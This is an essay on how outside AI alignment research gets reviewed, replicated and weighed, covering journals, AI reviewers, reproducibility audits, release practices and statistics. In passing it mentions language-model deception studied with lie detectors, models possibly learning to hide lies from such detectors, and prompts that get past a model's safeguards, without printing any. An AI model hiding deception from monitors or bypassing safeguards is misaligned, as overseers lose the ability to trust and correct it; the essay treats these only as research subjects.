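Anyone can volunteer to review a particular submission or suggest somebody else, and the editor decides whether that person is qualified. The physics journal SciPost Physics already publishes a list of the papers under review and invites reports on them. Accepting volunteers and suggestions should help with papers on unusual topics, for which an editor may not know the right people. It also lets outside researchers become reviewers without knowing an editor.

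Friends and rivals of the author may volunteer too. The journal argues that this is no worse than the usual practice of asking authors to suggest reviewers. Editors can ask about conflicts of interest, but in a small field they may have trouble finding a qualified reviewer without one.

Reviewers will be anonymous during the review, and the discussion will be private. If the journal accepts the paper, it will publish the reviewers' names by default. Authors must post a preprint under their own names before submitting, so reviewers will know whose work they are reading or can easily find out. Bias towards famous authors and institutions could therefore affect the reviews, though the reviewer abstract at least requires someone to give reasons.

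#### What it accepts

The Alignment Journal has three main criteria:

- **Correctness.** The claims have to be believable, and results that are hard to reproduce count for less.
- **Insight.** The paper has to improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score isn't enough.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing to read now.

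Under correctness, the journal requires authors to present caveats "with prominence appropriate to their seriousness", which may mean putting them in the abstract. This would rule out the paper whose title says that language models don't deceive people, because the author mentions only near the end that they tested one model. If the authors have not shared the code or data that others need, reviewers should warn readers in the reviewer abstract.

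The journal wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as theorems and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It also wants more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure. Outsiders can do much of this work without access to a lab's models. However, one of the managing editors had said earlier that the journal didn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments.

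Editors will reject many other kinds of work without sending them to reviewers. These include benchmarks, datasets and most evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, unless the paper also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance. A paper that reports something found inside a model needs a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems are an exception, but outsiders often lack the access to carry them out.

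Under these rules, the journal would probably have rejected two of the best-known outside results in alignment, the logit lens and glitch token posts, because both reported findings about models without making a formal claim. Activation addition might have needed a theory of why adding vectors works. The lie detector with 95% accuracy would also have had little chance of acceptance unless the paper could explain what such a detector can and cannot prove.

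The editors are entitled to specialise in theory, which they argue existing conferences serve badly. But because they do, a rejection will often reflect the type of paper rather than its quality.

The preprint rule is another obstacle. Authors must have posted the paper on arXiv or one of four other servers, and a forum post doesn't count. The journal exempts types of paper that the appropriate server refuses, such as position papers, which arXiv no longer accepts without peer review. It hasn't announced an exemption for first-time authors who can't find anyone to endorse them on arXiv. The editors could easily fix this by accepting papers posted on any site that gives them a date and a permanent address.

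### The Unjournal, conferences and workshops

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public but doesn't publish papers itself. It posts their evaluations and ratings along with a manager's summary and the authors' response. Anyone can submit their own work or suggest someone else's, and authors can still publish in a journal. Because a paper doesn't have to be accepted to get a public evaluation, readers can also learn what experts thought was wrong with weak papers.

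This kind of review would suit outside alignment experiments well, but The Unjournal concentrates on economics, policy and other social sciences. In *Team Discussion* (April 2026), The Unjournal's staff asked whether to cover more technical AI safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal. The experiments that the Alignment Journal declines would be an obvious place to start.

The team worried about speed, since people may need AI research assessed quickly. The Unjournal (2026) collected suggestions, including booking evaluators before choosing the papers and asking them for one hour's work on the most important point. For the lie detector, an hour might be enough to check whether the false statements in the test set were longer than the true ones. Another suggestion was to put AI developers' own technical reports, which usually get no peer review, through the same process.

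Conferences remain the main place to get formal review of an experiment, and outsiders can submit to them, though sometimes with a delay. Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference on the mathematics of machine learning, takes submissions through OpenReview, where new users with an institutional email address get an account automatically and others can wait up to two weeks for a moderator, according to the conference's *Submission instructions*. The conference requires authors to include all their proofs but warns that reviewers may not read past the first 12 pages, so acceptance doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the later proofs.

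Workshops, smaller meetings often attached to a conference, are easier to get into and usually let authors publish the work elsewhere. The Alignment Journal's founders think they filter out weak papers poorly and are expensive to attend. For an outside author, a workshop may still be the cheapest way to meet people who can give feedback on the next draft.

| Venue | Who reviews | What readers see | Time | Cost of review | What outsiders can enter |
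|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Anyone interested | All the comments | Hours or days | None | Any post the moderators allow |
| LessWrong's annual review | Volunteers | Reviews and vote totals | A year or more | Mostly unpaid | Posts that members nominate |
| Large conferences | Assigned researchers | The decision, and sometimes the reviews | Three months or more | Mostly unpaid | Complete papers, of which 70 to 80% are rejected |
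| Alignment Journal (plans) | Paid experts, including some who volunteer | A reviewer abstract, if accepted | Four weeks for first reviews | About $3,000 | Mainly theory, with a preprint |
| The Unjournal | Paid experts | Evaluations, ratings and the authors' response | Its staff want to be faster | Paid by The Unjournal | Mainly social science |

If the Alignment Journal works as planned, outsiders now have a good place to send theorems about AI agents. Someone with a modest experiment should probably post it on a forum, ask two or three named people to check a specific point, and submit a longer version to a workshop or conference. The forum post gets quick comments, and the later submission makes it more likely that a reviewer reads the whole paper.

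### AI reviewers

AAAI, a large AI conference, added one AI-generated review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. These reviews gave no score or recommendation, cost less than $1 per paper, and took under 24 hours in total. The Alignment Journal describes this trial in its survey of AI tools for peer review.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and conference officials rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest difference was in finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and significance. They also found the reviews long-winded and too concerned with minor points. About 47% thought the AI review had caught something that people would have struggled to catch,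 and 49% thought it had missed something people would have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and authors were more favourable than reviewers. In a more direct test, the organisers had a language model plant errors in 120 accepted papers, producing 783 altered versions, and counted how often an AI review identified the planted error. The detection rate was 21 percentage points higher for the conference's multi-step system than for a single prompt to a model. Errors planted by a language model may be easier for another model to find than the ones researchers make, so the system could catch a smaller share of researchers' own errors.

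Judging whether research is worth doing seems harder. The Alignment Journal's founders think models are quite good at finding smaller mistakes but still limited on questions that require understanding a long document as a whole.

The Unjournal had more encouraging results when it compared ratings by people and by models on a few dozen papers. According to the Alignment Journal's survey, the strongest models' overall ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings correlated with each other. These results are preliminary and very uncertain. They may also not carry over to alignment, because the overall quality of a social science paper depends partly on methods that a model can check, while the value of a new alignment idea depends much more on guessing what will turn out to matter. Matching the level of agreement between human reviewers is also not very hard if they often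 disagree.

The Alignment Journal plans to use AI mainly to find errors. Before a paper goes to reviewers, a model will look for problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mistake in a calculation or a standard counterargument that the author has ignored. If this screening proves accurate, the journal may send flagged papers back to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism. Reviewers will probably also get a report from a specialised AI service, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

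AI can also improve what human reviewers write. At ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested changes, for example where a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. In blind comparisons of the two versions, people preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) would go further and let an AI model settle disputes between authors and reviewers. They argue that following a debate between the two sides is easier than writing a review, just as writing a review is easier than writing the paper. This could help an unknown author whose stubborn reviewer might otherwise win because the editor has no time to look into the dispute. Their evidence comes from one real paper that ICLR rejected, so it's too early to rely on the idea. The Alignment Journal expects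 it to work better for factual disputes than for disagreements about importance, which fits the complaints about AAAI's AI reviews.

Outside authors can get errors checked without waiting for a journal. Before they post, they can ask a model to look for errors for a dollar or less, or buy a report from a specialised service for $30 to $50. This probably helps them more than it helps lab employees, who can ask a colleague. They should take a claimed error seriously, because they can check it themselves, but give much less weight to a model's opinion of the work's importance.

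## What should authors release, and what counts as replication?

A reviewer, human or AI, can check only what the author has released. Two early attempts to prove the fifth Busy Beaver value, which a mostly non-academic group proved in 2024, were hard to check for this reason. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev released a program that he said could settle every five-state machine except 43. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and Blanchard and colleagues describe its results as difficult to verify. In 2008 Joachim Hertel published a method that he said left 1,000 machines unsettled, and he claimed to have proved by hand that 900 of those never halt. He documented the method, but Blanchard and colleagues know of no public copy of his code or the 900 proofs, so anyone who wanted to check his result had to redo the work.

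Georgiev's code was unpleasant to read, but people could run it and study how it worked. The Busy Beaver group simplified and improved one of its techniques, then used it to settle more than 99.87% of the machines that don't simply loop. All thirteen machines that eventually needed individual proofs were either on his list of 43 or among those he said he had solved by hand. So authors should release their files even if they have no time to tidy them. This won't always make the work easy to check, and Blanchard and colleagues think Hertel's 900 proofs would have been tedious to verify even if he had published them.

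### What to release with an experiment

For an alignment experiment, such as the lie detector with 95% accuracy, a stranger needs more than the code:

| Release | What a stranger can check with it |
|---|---|
| Code | Whether the method does what the text describes |
| Software versions and hardware | Whether a different result comes from the method or from an updated library |
| Exact model version and test dates | Whether they are testing the same model |
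| Prompts and data | Whether the test contains a giveaway, such as longer false statements |
| Raw outputs | Whether they would have marked the same answers as lies |
| Random seeds | Whether the same number comes out again, and whether other seeds give a worse one |
| Grading rules | How the author decided doubtful cases |
| Failed and discarded runs | How many attempts the author made before the reported one |

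Releasing code matters because papers sometimes describe their code incorrectly. In July 2026 SAI, a company that reviews research, audited the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, describes one whose main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters. In the released model, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Another paper contained a table of results from a judge model, but the released code didn't include that model or any script that could produce the table.

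A commercial model's product name isn't enough to identify it. According to papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, one team monitored 93 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which programs use a model) for 23 days and detected eight cases in which the model behind an endpoint was replaced. An author who ran half of an experiment before such a replacement and half after it would have unknowingly tested two models.

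Releasing raw outputs probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Ten thousand 300-word answers take up about 20 megabytes, and an outsider can regrade a sample of them without any computing power, even after the company has withdrawn the model. A log of failed runs also takes little effort, and it would have exposed the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test, where the models repeated nearly identical training until one run scored better by chance. Retraining with other seeds could also have exposed them, but an outsider would have had to pay for the extra training.

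A pile of files still leaves a stranger guessing which script produces which number. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, solved this with a checklist that has one row for every experimental table and figure. Authors give the command to run, the expected output and running time, how far the result may vary, whether the data are available, and whether others can reproduce all, part or none of the result. The lie detector's author might write:

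> Running evaluate.py repeats the whole test from the included questions to reproduce the accuracy in the main results table. The result should be 95%, give or take one point, after 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The table is partly reproducible because we have not released the prompts used in the last row, which get past a model's safeguards.

The sentence about repeating the whole test is useful because some scripts only appear to repeat it. As Dong and colleagues point out, a script can recreate a table from numbers the authors saved earlier, without running any experiment.

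### What to release with an argument

A lot of outside alignment work has no code to release. For a conceptual argument, authors can instead release definitions, numbered premises and, where possible, formal proofs.

Suppose the lie detector's author also argues that the method will work on much more capable models. The argument might be:

1. A model that lies represents the truth somewhere in its internal activity.
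2. A simple detector can learn to read that representation, however capable the model is.
3. So detectors of this kind will keep working as models improve.

A critic can now accept the first premise, reject the second and say why in a paragraph. Numbering also makes gaps easier to notice. Here, the conclusion also requires that nobody will train models in a way that hides the truth from the detector, a premise many people would reject. Kokotajlo and Shimi spent much of their public exchange about computing power on whether Kokotajlo's post had assumed something, and a numbered list might have prevented the misunderstanding.

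Authors should define their terms with the same care. If "lie" means any false statement, the first premise is doubtful, because a model can output a false statement without representing the truth anywhere. If it means a statement that the model represents as false, the premise is almost true by definition, but the author then has to show that the test questions contained lies in that sense.

For mathematical work, a computer-checked proof lets readers skip the steps and concentrate on the definitions. Ordinary written proofs contain many slips, even after peer review. 程 reports that a GPT-5-based checking system flagged an average of 4.7 objective errors per paper in published AI research, more than half of them in mathematics and formulas. Many were presumably minor, but a reader who finds one must work out whether the conclusion depends on it.

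### Badges and checklists

Some conferences give papers badges for their artifacts. The definitions come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists:

- **Available** means that the authors have put the files in a permanent public archive. At OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages, nobody has to evaluate the files for this badge.
- **Functional** means that a committee found the files documented, consistent, complete and possible to run. **Reusable** is a higher level of the same badge.
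- **Results Reproduced** means that someone else obtained the main results with help from the authors' files. sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for conferences on computer systems, allows for small differences, as long as the results are consistent with the paper's main claims.
- **Results Replicated** means that someone else obtained the main results without the authors' files, as FSE, a software engineering conference, explains to its reviewers.

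Older badges can mislead because ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, and left the original documents unchanged. A paper that earned a "replicated" badge in 2019 may only have had its own code rerun.

A missing badge is weak evidence against a machine-learning paper. cTuning, a group that organises artifact evaluations, warns that retraining a deep learning model can take weeks or months, so some papers cannot earn the reproduced badge however good they are. Forum authors can't earn any badge, because only venues with a committee award them, but they can still meet the standard for "available" by depositing their files in a free archive.

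NeurIPS instead has authors complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and the effects of their work on society, and rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing, according to a copy of its guidelines. The checklist doesn't count towards the page limit, so authors can answer fully without cutting the paper.

### Do the rules work?

At five leading AI conferences, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. These figures come from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, in which Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from those conferences.

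Checklists don't seem to have been the cause. Coakley and colleagues measured how fast seven kinds of documentation were improving at each conference before and after it introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Of the 35 trends, 15 were steeper afterwards, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster afterwards at every conference, most of all at NeurIPS.

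This is weaker evidence against checklists than it sounds. Open data had little room to improve, since 91% of papers used it by 2024, and ICML had only two years of data after its checklist. Without a similar group of conferences that never adopted a checklist, we can't tell what would have happened without one. But the results make it hard to argue that checklists caused most of the progress.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They relied on an earlier study rather than rerunning anything themselves. In that study, people reproduced 6 of 7 papers (86%) with open code and data, and 5 of 15 (33%) with open data only. With so few papers, the true rate for open code and data could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

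A link to code also doesn't mean that the code is complete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of the papers, but for only 8 papers could the system find the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these reports and judged only 1.7% to be wrong, though they considered some others trivial.

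Iversen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone checks the answers on conference checklists, which could explain why the lists achieve so little. At the STAI-X 2026 conference, which did check, Dong and colleagues gave an AI agent the authors' declarations and code for 36 accepted papers, and the agent examined 133 tables and figures. After people reviewed the issues it flagged, 20 issues from ten papers went to their authors. The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings until its authors had dealt with them. All 20 were eventually closed, though in some cases nobody had confirmed the full result.

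STAI-X had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many authors would have fixed their files anyway. But authors plausibly take more care over a declaration when publication depends on it. A forum wouldn't have the resources to check every post this way, but a funder could ask for the same checks before making a grant's last payment.

### AI agents that rerun papers

The audits at NeurIPS and STAI-X would have been too expensive with human experts alone. AI agents are already good at the easiest version of the task, which is rerunning released code from papers known to be reproducible. *CORE-Bench*, which tests this, has become too easy to distinguish between the best models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can still learn from it.

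Agents do much worse on papers that weren't selected for working code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) chose one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, decided in advance how close a new result had to be to the original, and gave four agents one attempt each.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the test | 41% |
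| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper, train and test | 15% |

The pattern suggests that releasing more helps, although the three groups of papers may differ in other ways. An agent that starts from the authors' trained model also checks less, because it can confirm the model's final score but not that the paper's training method would produce such a model.

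Failure often had more to do with the agent than with the paper. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was implementing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers along the way. Raff, a human researcher, had earlier reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code, though he may have picked papers that suited him. None of the four agents used a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so today's best agents could probably do better. Training can also improve agents' performance. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a fairly small model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen before.

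SAI's results for the ICML oral papers look even worse. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that SAI completed 105 full attempts. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 程 counts the same eight out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, so the success rate is 8 or 9%, depending on which total is used. Reproducing more than 80% of a paper's claims is a much harder standard than reproducing the single result per paper in RECLAIM. The common problems were code that wouldn't run, missing files and incomplete instructions. 程 stresses that a failed reproduction is far from proof of fraud.

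ICML, one of the field's main conferences, honoured these papers, which were in the top 0.7% of submissions. Readers who dismiss outside work because its code doesn't run the first time would also have to dismiss most of these papers.

A public event in the summer of 2026 covered more papers in less depth. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes how 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. Automated judges found that participants had fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), and that 23% of the papers had at least one refuted or contested claim. Some authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers.

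The participants also made mistakes. Separate teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, and some refutations were wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew because the participant had compared running times in different units.

Even a correct report that code failed to run may not call for any action. At STAI-X, 85 of the agent's 133 checks were unsuccessful, but 68 of those gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. An experiment might depend on private data, for example, or take too long to rerun. Three of the 48 successful checks did raise a problem. Dong and colleagues give an invented example in which the code runs successfully but prints error values of 0.64 and 0.36 where the paper has 0.80 and 0.60, because the code leaves out a square root.

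Anyone who plans to announce that an outside result failed to reproduce should first send its author the logs from the replication attempt. A well-known lab can recover from a mistaken announcement more easily than someone with one paper can.

### When nobody can rerun the experiment

Four of the ICML oral papers relied on models that companies have since taken offline, so nobody can rerun those experiments, however good the code is. This is a serious problem for alignment, because people often want to know how a particular commercial model behaves. RECLAIM left out papers that needed paid access to a commercial model, so its success rates don't cover such work.

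Authors can't keep a company's model online, but they can repeat the main test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. If a lie detector, for example, works on both models, later researchers can at least check the result on the open one. If the claim is only about the commercial model, the raw outputs may soon be the only evidence researchers can check.

Replication can also be expensive. SAI put the median cost of fully reproducing an ICML oral paper at about $8,900, and 17 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. Salunkhe and colleagues reduced costs by looking for the cheapest experiment in each paper that still supported its central claim. None of their targets needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At the $2 an hour they assumed, 96 hours costs $192. Authors could make replication easier by naming this experiment themselves and saying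 what it costs to run. Only 20 of the 100 papers in RECLAIM gave enough detail for readers to get the computing cost directly from the text.

Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably gets instructions for a weapon out of a current model. The NeurIPS code of ethics, on which the checklist draws, covers harms from the research process as well as from its results. But if an author withholds the prompts and gives only a success rate, readers have to take the number on trust, and they are less likely to trust a stranger.

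Controlled access is a reasonable compromise. The author gives the full material to a trusted organisation, which lets vetted people test it and publish what they find. Everyone else gets the code, the grading rules and a harmless version of the test, such as prompts that try to make a model reveal an invented password. The author can also publish a hash of the withheld file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file, and use it later to prove that the testers saw the original prompts.

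Controlled access also has drawbacks. Salunkhe and colleagues counted anything behind a permission request as unavailable, and most readers will experience it that way. If the organisation admits only people from labs and universities, independent researchers cannot check institutional work. The organisation could instead ask applicants for a verified identity, a reason for access and a reference from someone who knows their work.

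### The same model or a new one?

A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction, because more has changed. Suppose another researcher writes a new version of the lie detector, tries it on a different model with different questions, and gets 62%. The detector may not work on that model, the original questions may have contained a giveaway, or the new code may have a bug.

It is easier to interpret the result if the stranger changes one thing at a time:

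| Code | Questions | Model | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's | Original | Original | 95% |
| New | Original | Original | 94% |
| New | New | Original | 91% |
| New | New | New | 62% |

The new code works and the questions account for little of the drop, so the new model is the likely cause. If the author said in advance that the detector should work on models like this one, the result has failed to replicate. Otherwise, the stranger has found a limit on where the detector works.

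The two conflicting replications of the J-lens, Anthropic's method for reading a model's internal activity, used different code and models of very different sizes. Running both sets of code on both the small and the large models would make it much clearer whether size explains the disagreement.

Two of the reproduction studies due at NeurIPS in December 2026 examine the same interpretability paper, on a type of network called a bilinear MLP. Because the two teams are independent, readers rely less on either one having avoided mistakes.

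### When the effect shrinks

The effect is often smaller in a replication than in the original study, and people then disagree about whether the finding held up. Suppose an outside author reports that a training method cut a model's deceptive answers from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 percentage points. The author tested the model on about 130 prompts both before and after training, so the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 6 points. A second team repeats the test with about 300 prompts and finds a drop of 8 points, with a standard error of 4.

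The second drop is less than half the first, but both numbers are uncertain. To see whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by its own standard error:

$$z = \frac{20 - 8}{\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{12}{7.2} \approx 1.66$$

By convention, the gap is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96, which it isn't here. If both teams were measuring the same effect, their results would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time.

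Comparing the 95% confidence intervals by eye would misleadingly suggest the opposite, because each interval allows for the chance error in only one study, while the difference between the estimates includes the errors of both. The original study's interval runs from about 8.2 to 31.8, which just excludes the replication's estimate of 8, and the replication's runs from 0.2 to 15.8, which excludes the original estimate of 20.

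If the results are compatible, we can pool them, giving each a weight of one divided by its squared standard error so that the more precise study counts for more:

$$\frac{20/6^2 + 8/4^2}{1/6^2 + 1/4^2} = \frac{0.556 + 0.500}{0.028 + 0.063} \approx 11.7$$

The best estimate is a drop of about 12 points, a little over half of what the original author reported. The pooled standard error is 3.3, which gives a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 points.

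Two results can be compatible even if the true effects differ. If the effects differed by 12 points, we would detect the difference only about 38% of the time with studies of this size. If the second team used a different model, for example, the method might cut deception by 20 points on one model and 8 on the other, and 11.7 would not be the right figure for either model.

Pooling also assumes that the original number isn't inflated. If the true effect were 8 points and authors published only statistically significant drops, the published drops from studies as small as the first would average about 15 points. When the original author didn't register the test in advance and kept no log of discarded runs, the true effect may well be closer to the replication's 8 than to the pooled 11.7.

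Both teams should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. If a company would adopt the training method only for a drop of at least 5 points, the pooled result narrowly favours adoption, but the replication alone is inconclusive. Running a few hundred more prompts would probably be a better use of time than arguing about whether the finding "replicated".

### Who would pay, and who would get the credit?

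Checking other people's work is cheap compared with producing it. One per cent of the $205 million that Coefficient Giving has put into work on advanced AI since 2024 would pay for about 230 reproductions at SAI's median cost, and many outside experiments are much smaller than those in an ICML oral paper. The natural funders to ask would be the Alignment Journal's three supporters (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research), since the journal already seeks refutations. One reason to spend the money, given in *Position*, is that flawed but celebrated papers draw attention away from more careful work and waste the time of people who build on them.

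AI developers could contribute computing time and access to retired models, but somebody else should choose which papers to check because developers have an interest in the results. A little funding can pay for many simple checks. The organisers of the ICML event offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). That is at most $15,000 for more than 2,000 papers, though participants may also have paid for their own agents.

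Lack of credit may be a bigger problem than lack of money, since a researcher who spends two months confirming someone else's result has received little recognition for it. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), an annual event for such studies, became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites successful replications as well as failed ones. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the new track as the latest of several steps to encourage this work. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, and the audit by Iversen and colleagues won its best paper award.

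The track has two drawbacks for outside alignment research: the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each study, and the study must concern work published in a top machine-learning conference or journal since 2025. A careful replication of a LessWrong post would not qualify. The Alignment Journal is open to refutations of published results and to experiments that test a general claim, but it would probably reject a replication that only shows how one more model behaves.

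Forums could do more without setting up a new venue. LessWrong could link to replications at the top of the original post, whatever their results, and include replications in its annual review. Original authors can add the replicators' names and findings to their own abstracts. People who release useful files also deserve credit, even if it comes late. Georgiev, whose undocumented Pascal program dates from 2003, is a named author on the 2025 paper on the fifth Busy Beaver value.

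## How should one outside result be weighed and integrated?

Few outside results come with a replication. Someone who has just read a promising post usually has the text, perhaps some code, an upvote count and the name of an unfamiliar author. They have to use these to judge how likely the result is to be true, and whether that is likely enough for their intended use.

### Checking the work or trusting the people who praise it

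In 2024 a LessWrong user distinguished two ways of judging research. In direct evaluation, people see the research achieve its goal. For example, an unknown inventor could prove a theory of flight by building a machine that flew. In "eigen-evaluation", research counts as good because respected people think it is, and they are respected because other respected people rate their work highly. The name comes from eigenvectors, the mathematics behind Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

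The LessWrong user thought alignment had to rely on eigen-evaluation for now. Nobody has aligned an AI far more capable than people, so nobody has seen which research helps.

A commenter objected that people can also check the reasoning. If several people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads and get different answers, they can compare their working and agree on 1,541 without relying on anyone's reputation. The original poster accepted the example but doubted that it extended to alignment research. Both had a point, since researchers can settle in this way whether a lie detector reaches 95% accuracy on a given test, but so far not whether lie detectors will help make a superhuman AI safe. Below, "direct evaluation" includes any check of the work itself.

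Eigen-evaluation can entrench a mistake. Suppose three established researchers each divide their trust equally between the other two, and a newcomer, whose work none of them has read, trusts all three equally. Everyone starts with 25% of the total weight and passes it on to the people they trust. After one round, each established researcher has a third of the weight and the newcomer has none, and further rounds don't change this. If the three share a false belief and the newcomer has posted a correct refutation, the refutation gets no weight.

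PageRank gives every page a little weight, even if nobody links to it. A research field could do something similar if a few respected people regularly read randomly chosen posts by unknown authors.

Deference also makes agreement look stronger than it is. If ten prominent researchers recommend a post but nine of them are relying on the first one's opinion, only one person has checked it. Some trust in other people's judgment is unavoidable, but it is much more reliable when those people have read the work themselves.

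### Which claims can people check?

Some research leaves readers much more dependent on reputation than other research does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined this in an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research. He was worried that people might be unable to evaluate what the systems produced, and he distinguished three kinds of field:

- In "number go up" fields, people judge work by a clear measure, such as how well a model predicts text.
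- In "normal science", they judge whether an experiment was a good one and what it means. This is less clear-cut, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer.

Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks their record in conceptual research is weaker, because disagreements there are widespread and long-lasting. Some alignment work is conceptual, including early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Conceptual claims can become testable as AI improves, and several already have.

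Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may lack that evidence about an AI system or a stranger on a forum. Evidence about the process matters more as the work becomes harder to judge.

By this reasoning, an author's employer should matter least for claims that anyone can test. It may not be a good guide to conceptual arguments either, because employers have had few chances to find out whose arguments were right.

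| Kind of claim | Invented example | What others need before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No agent of a certain type will resist being switched off | A proof assistant or two independent experts accept every step, and the definitions fit the real system |
| Rerunnable experiment | A detector classifies 95% of one open model's statements correctly | Someone else gets the result with the author's files, then with new questions on the model they plan to use |
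| Observation of a closed model | A prompt gets past a commercial model's safeguards | Dated transcripts, and a second person who saw the same behaviour or confirmation from the company |
| Conceptual argument | Training a model against a lie detector will teach it to hide its lies | Numbered premises, and critics with different views who have looked for a fatal gap and not found one |
| Forecast | Today's lie detectors will fail on the best models of 2028 | A clear test of who was right, the author's record on earlier forecasts, and a plan in case the forecast is wrong |

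Even a conceptual argument that meets this standard is usually a better reason to run a test than to trust a system. Many posts also mix several kinds of claim. A careful experiment on one model can appear just above a loose forecast about all future models, and the experiment's quality does little to support the forecast.

### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the probability that a claim is sound. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is sound divided by the probability that it isn't:

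$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often sound claims pass the check than unsound ones do.

Suppose 15% of claims are sound, and a check passes 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. Before the check, the odds that a claim is sound are 15 to 85, or 0.176. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.1 = 8, giving odds of 1.41, or a probability of about 59%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 claims, 120 of the 150 sound ones pass and so do 85 of the 850 unsound ones, so about 59% of the 205 that pass are sound.

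The 15% is curl's usual confirmed rate, used here only as an example because nobody knows the equivalent for alignment posts. If the rate for alignment posts were 5%, the same check would raise the probability to only 30%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 15% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author works at a well-known lab | 1.5 | 21% | 7% |
| The claim passes the check | 8 | 59% | 30% |
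| It passes two independent checks of this quality | 64 | 92% | 77% |
| It fails the check | 0.22 | 4% | 1% |

The ratio of 1.5 for affiliation is also invented. It means that sound claims are one and a half times as likely as unsound ones to come from a well-known lab. A reader might reasonably use a cue that weak to choose which of two posts to read first, but a claim supported only by a lab's name is still probably unsound.

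Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once we know whether the claim is sound. Suppose three prominent researchers endorse a post, and each endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. If the endorsements were independent, together they would raise the probability that the post's claim is sound from 15% to 83%. If the second and third researchers just followed the first, the probability should rise only to 35%.

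Other signals overlap in less obvious ways. Reviewers who can see a famous author's name tend to rate the paper more favourably, so counting both the name and the favourable review partly counts the name twice. Upvotes and citations may both result from one influential recommendation. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may miss the same error.

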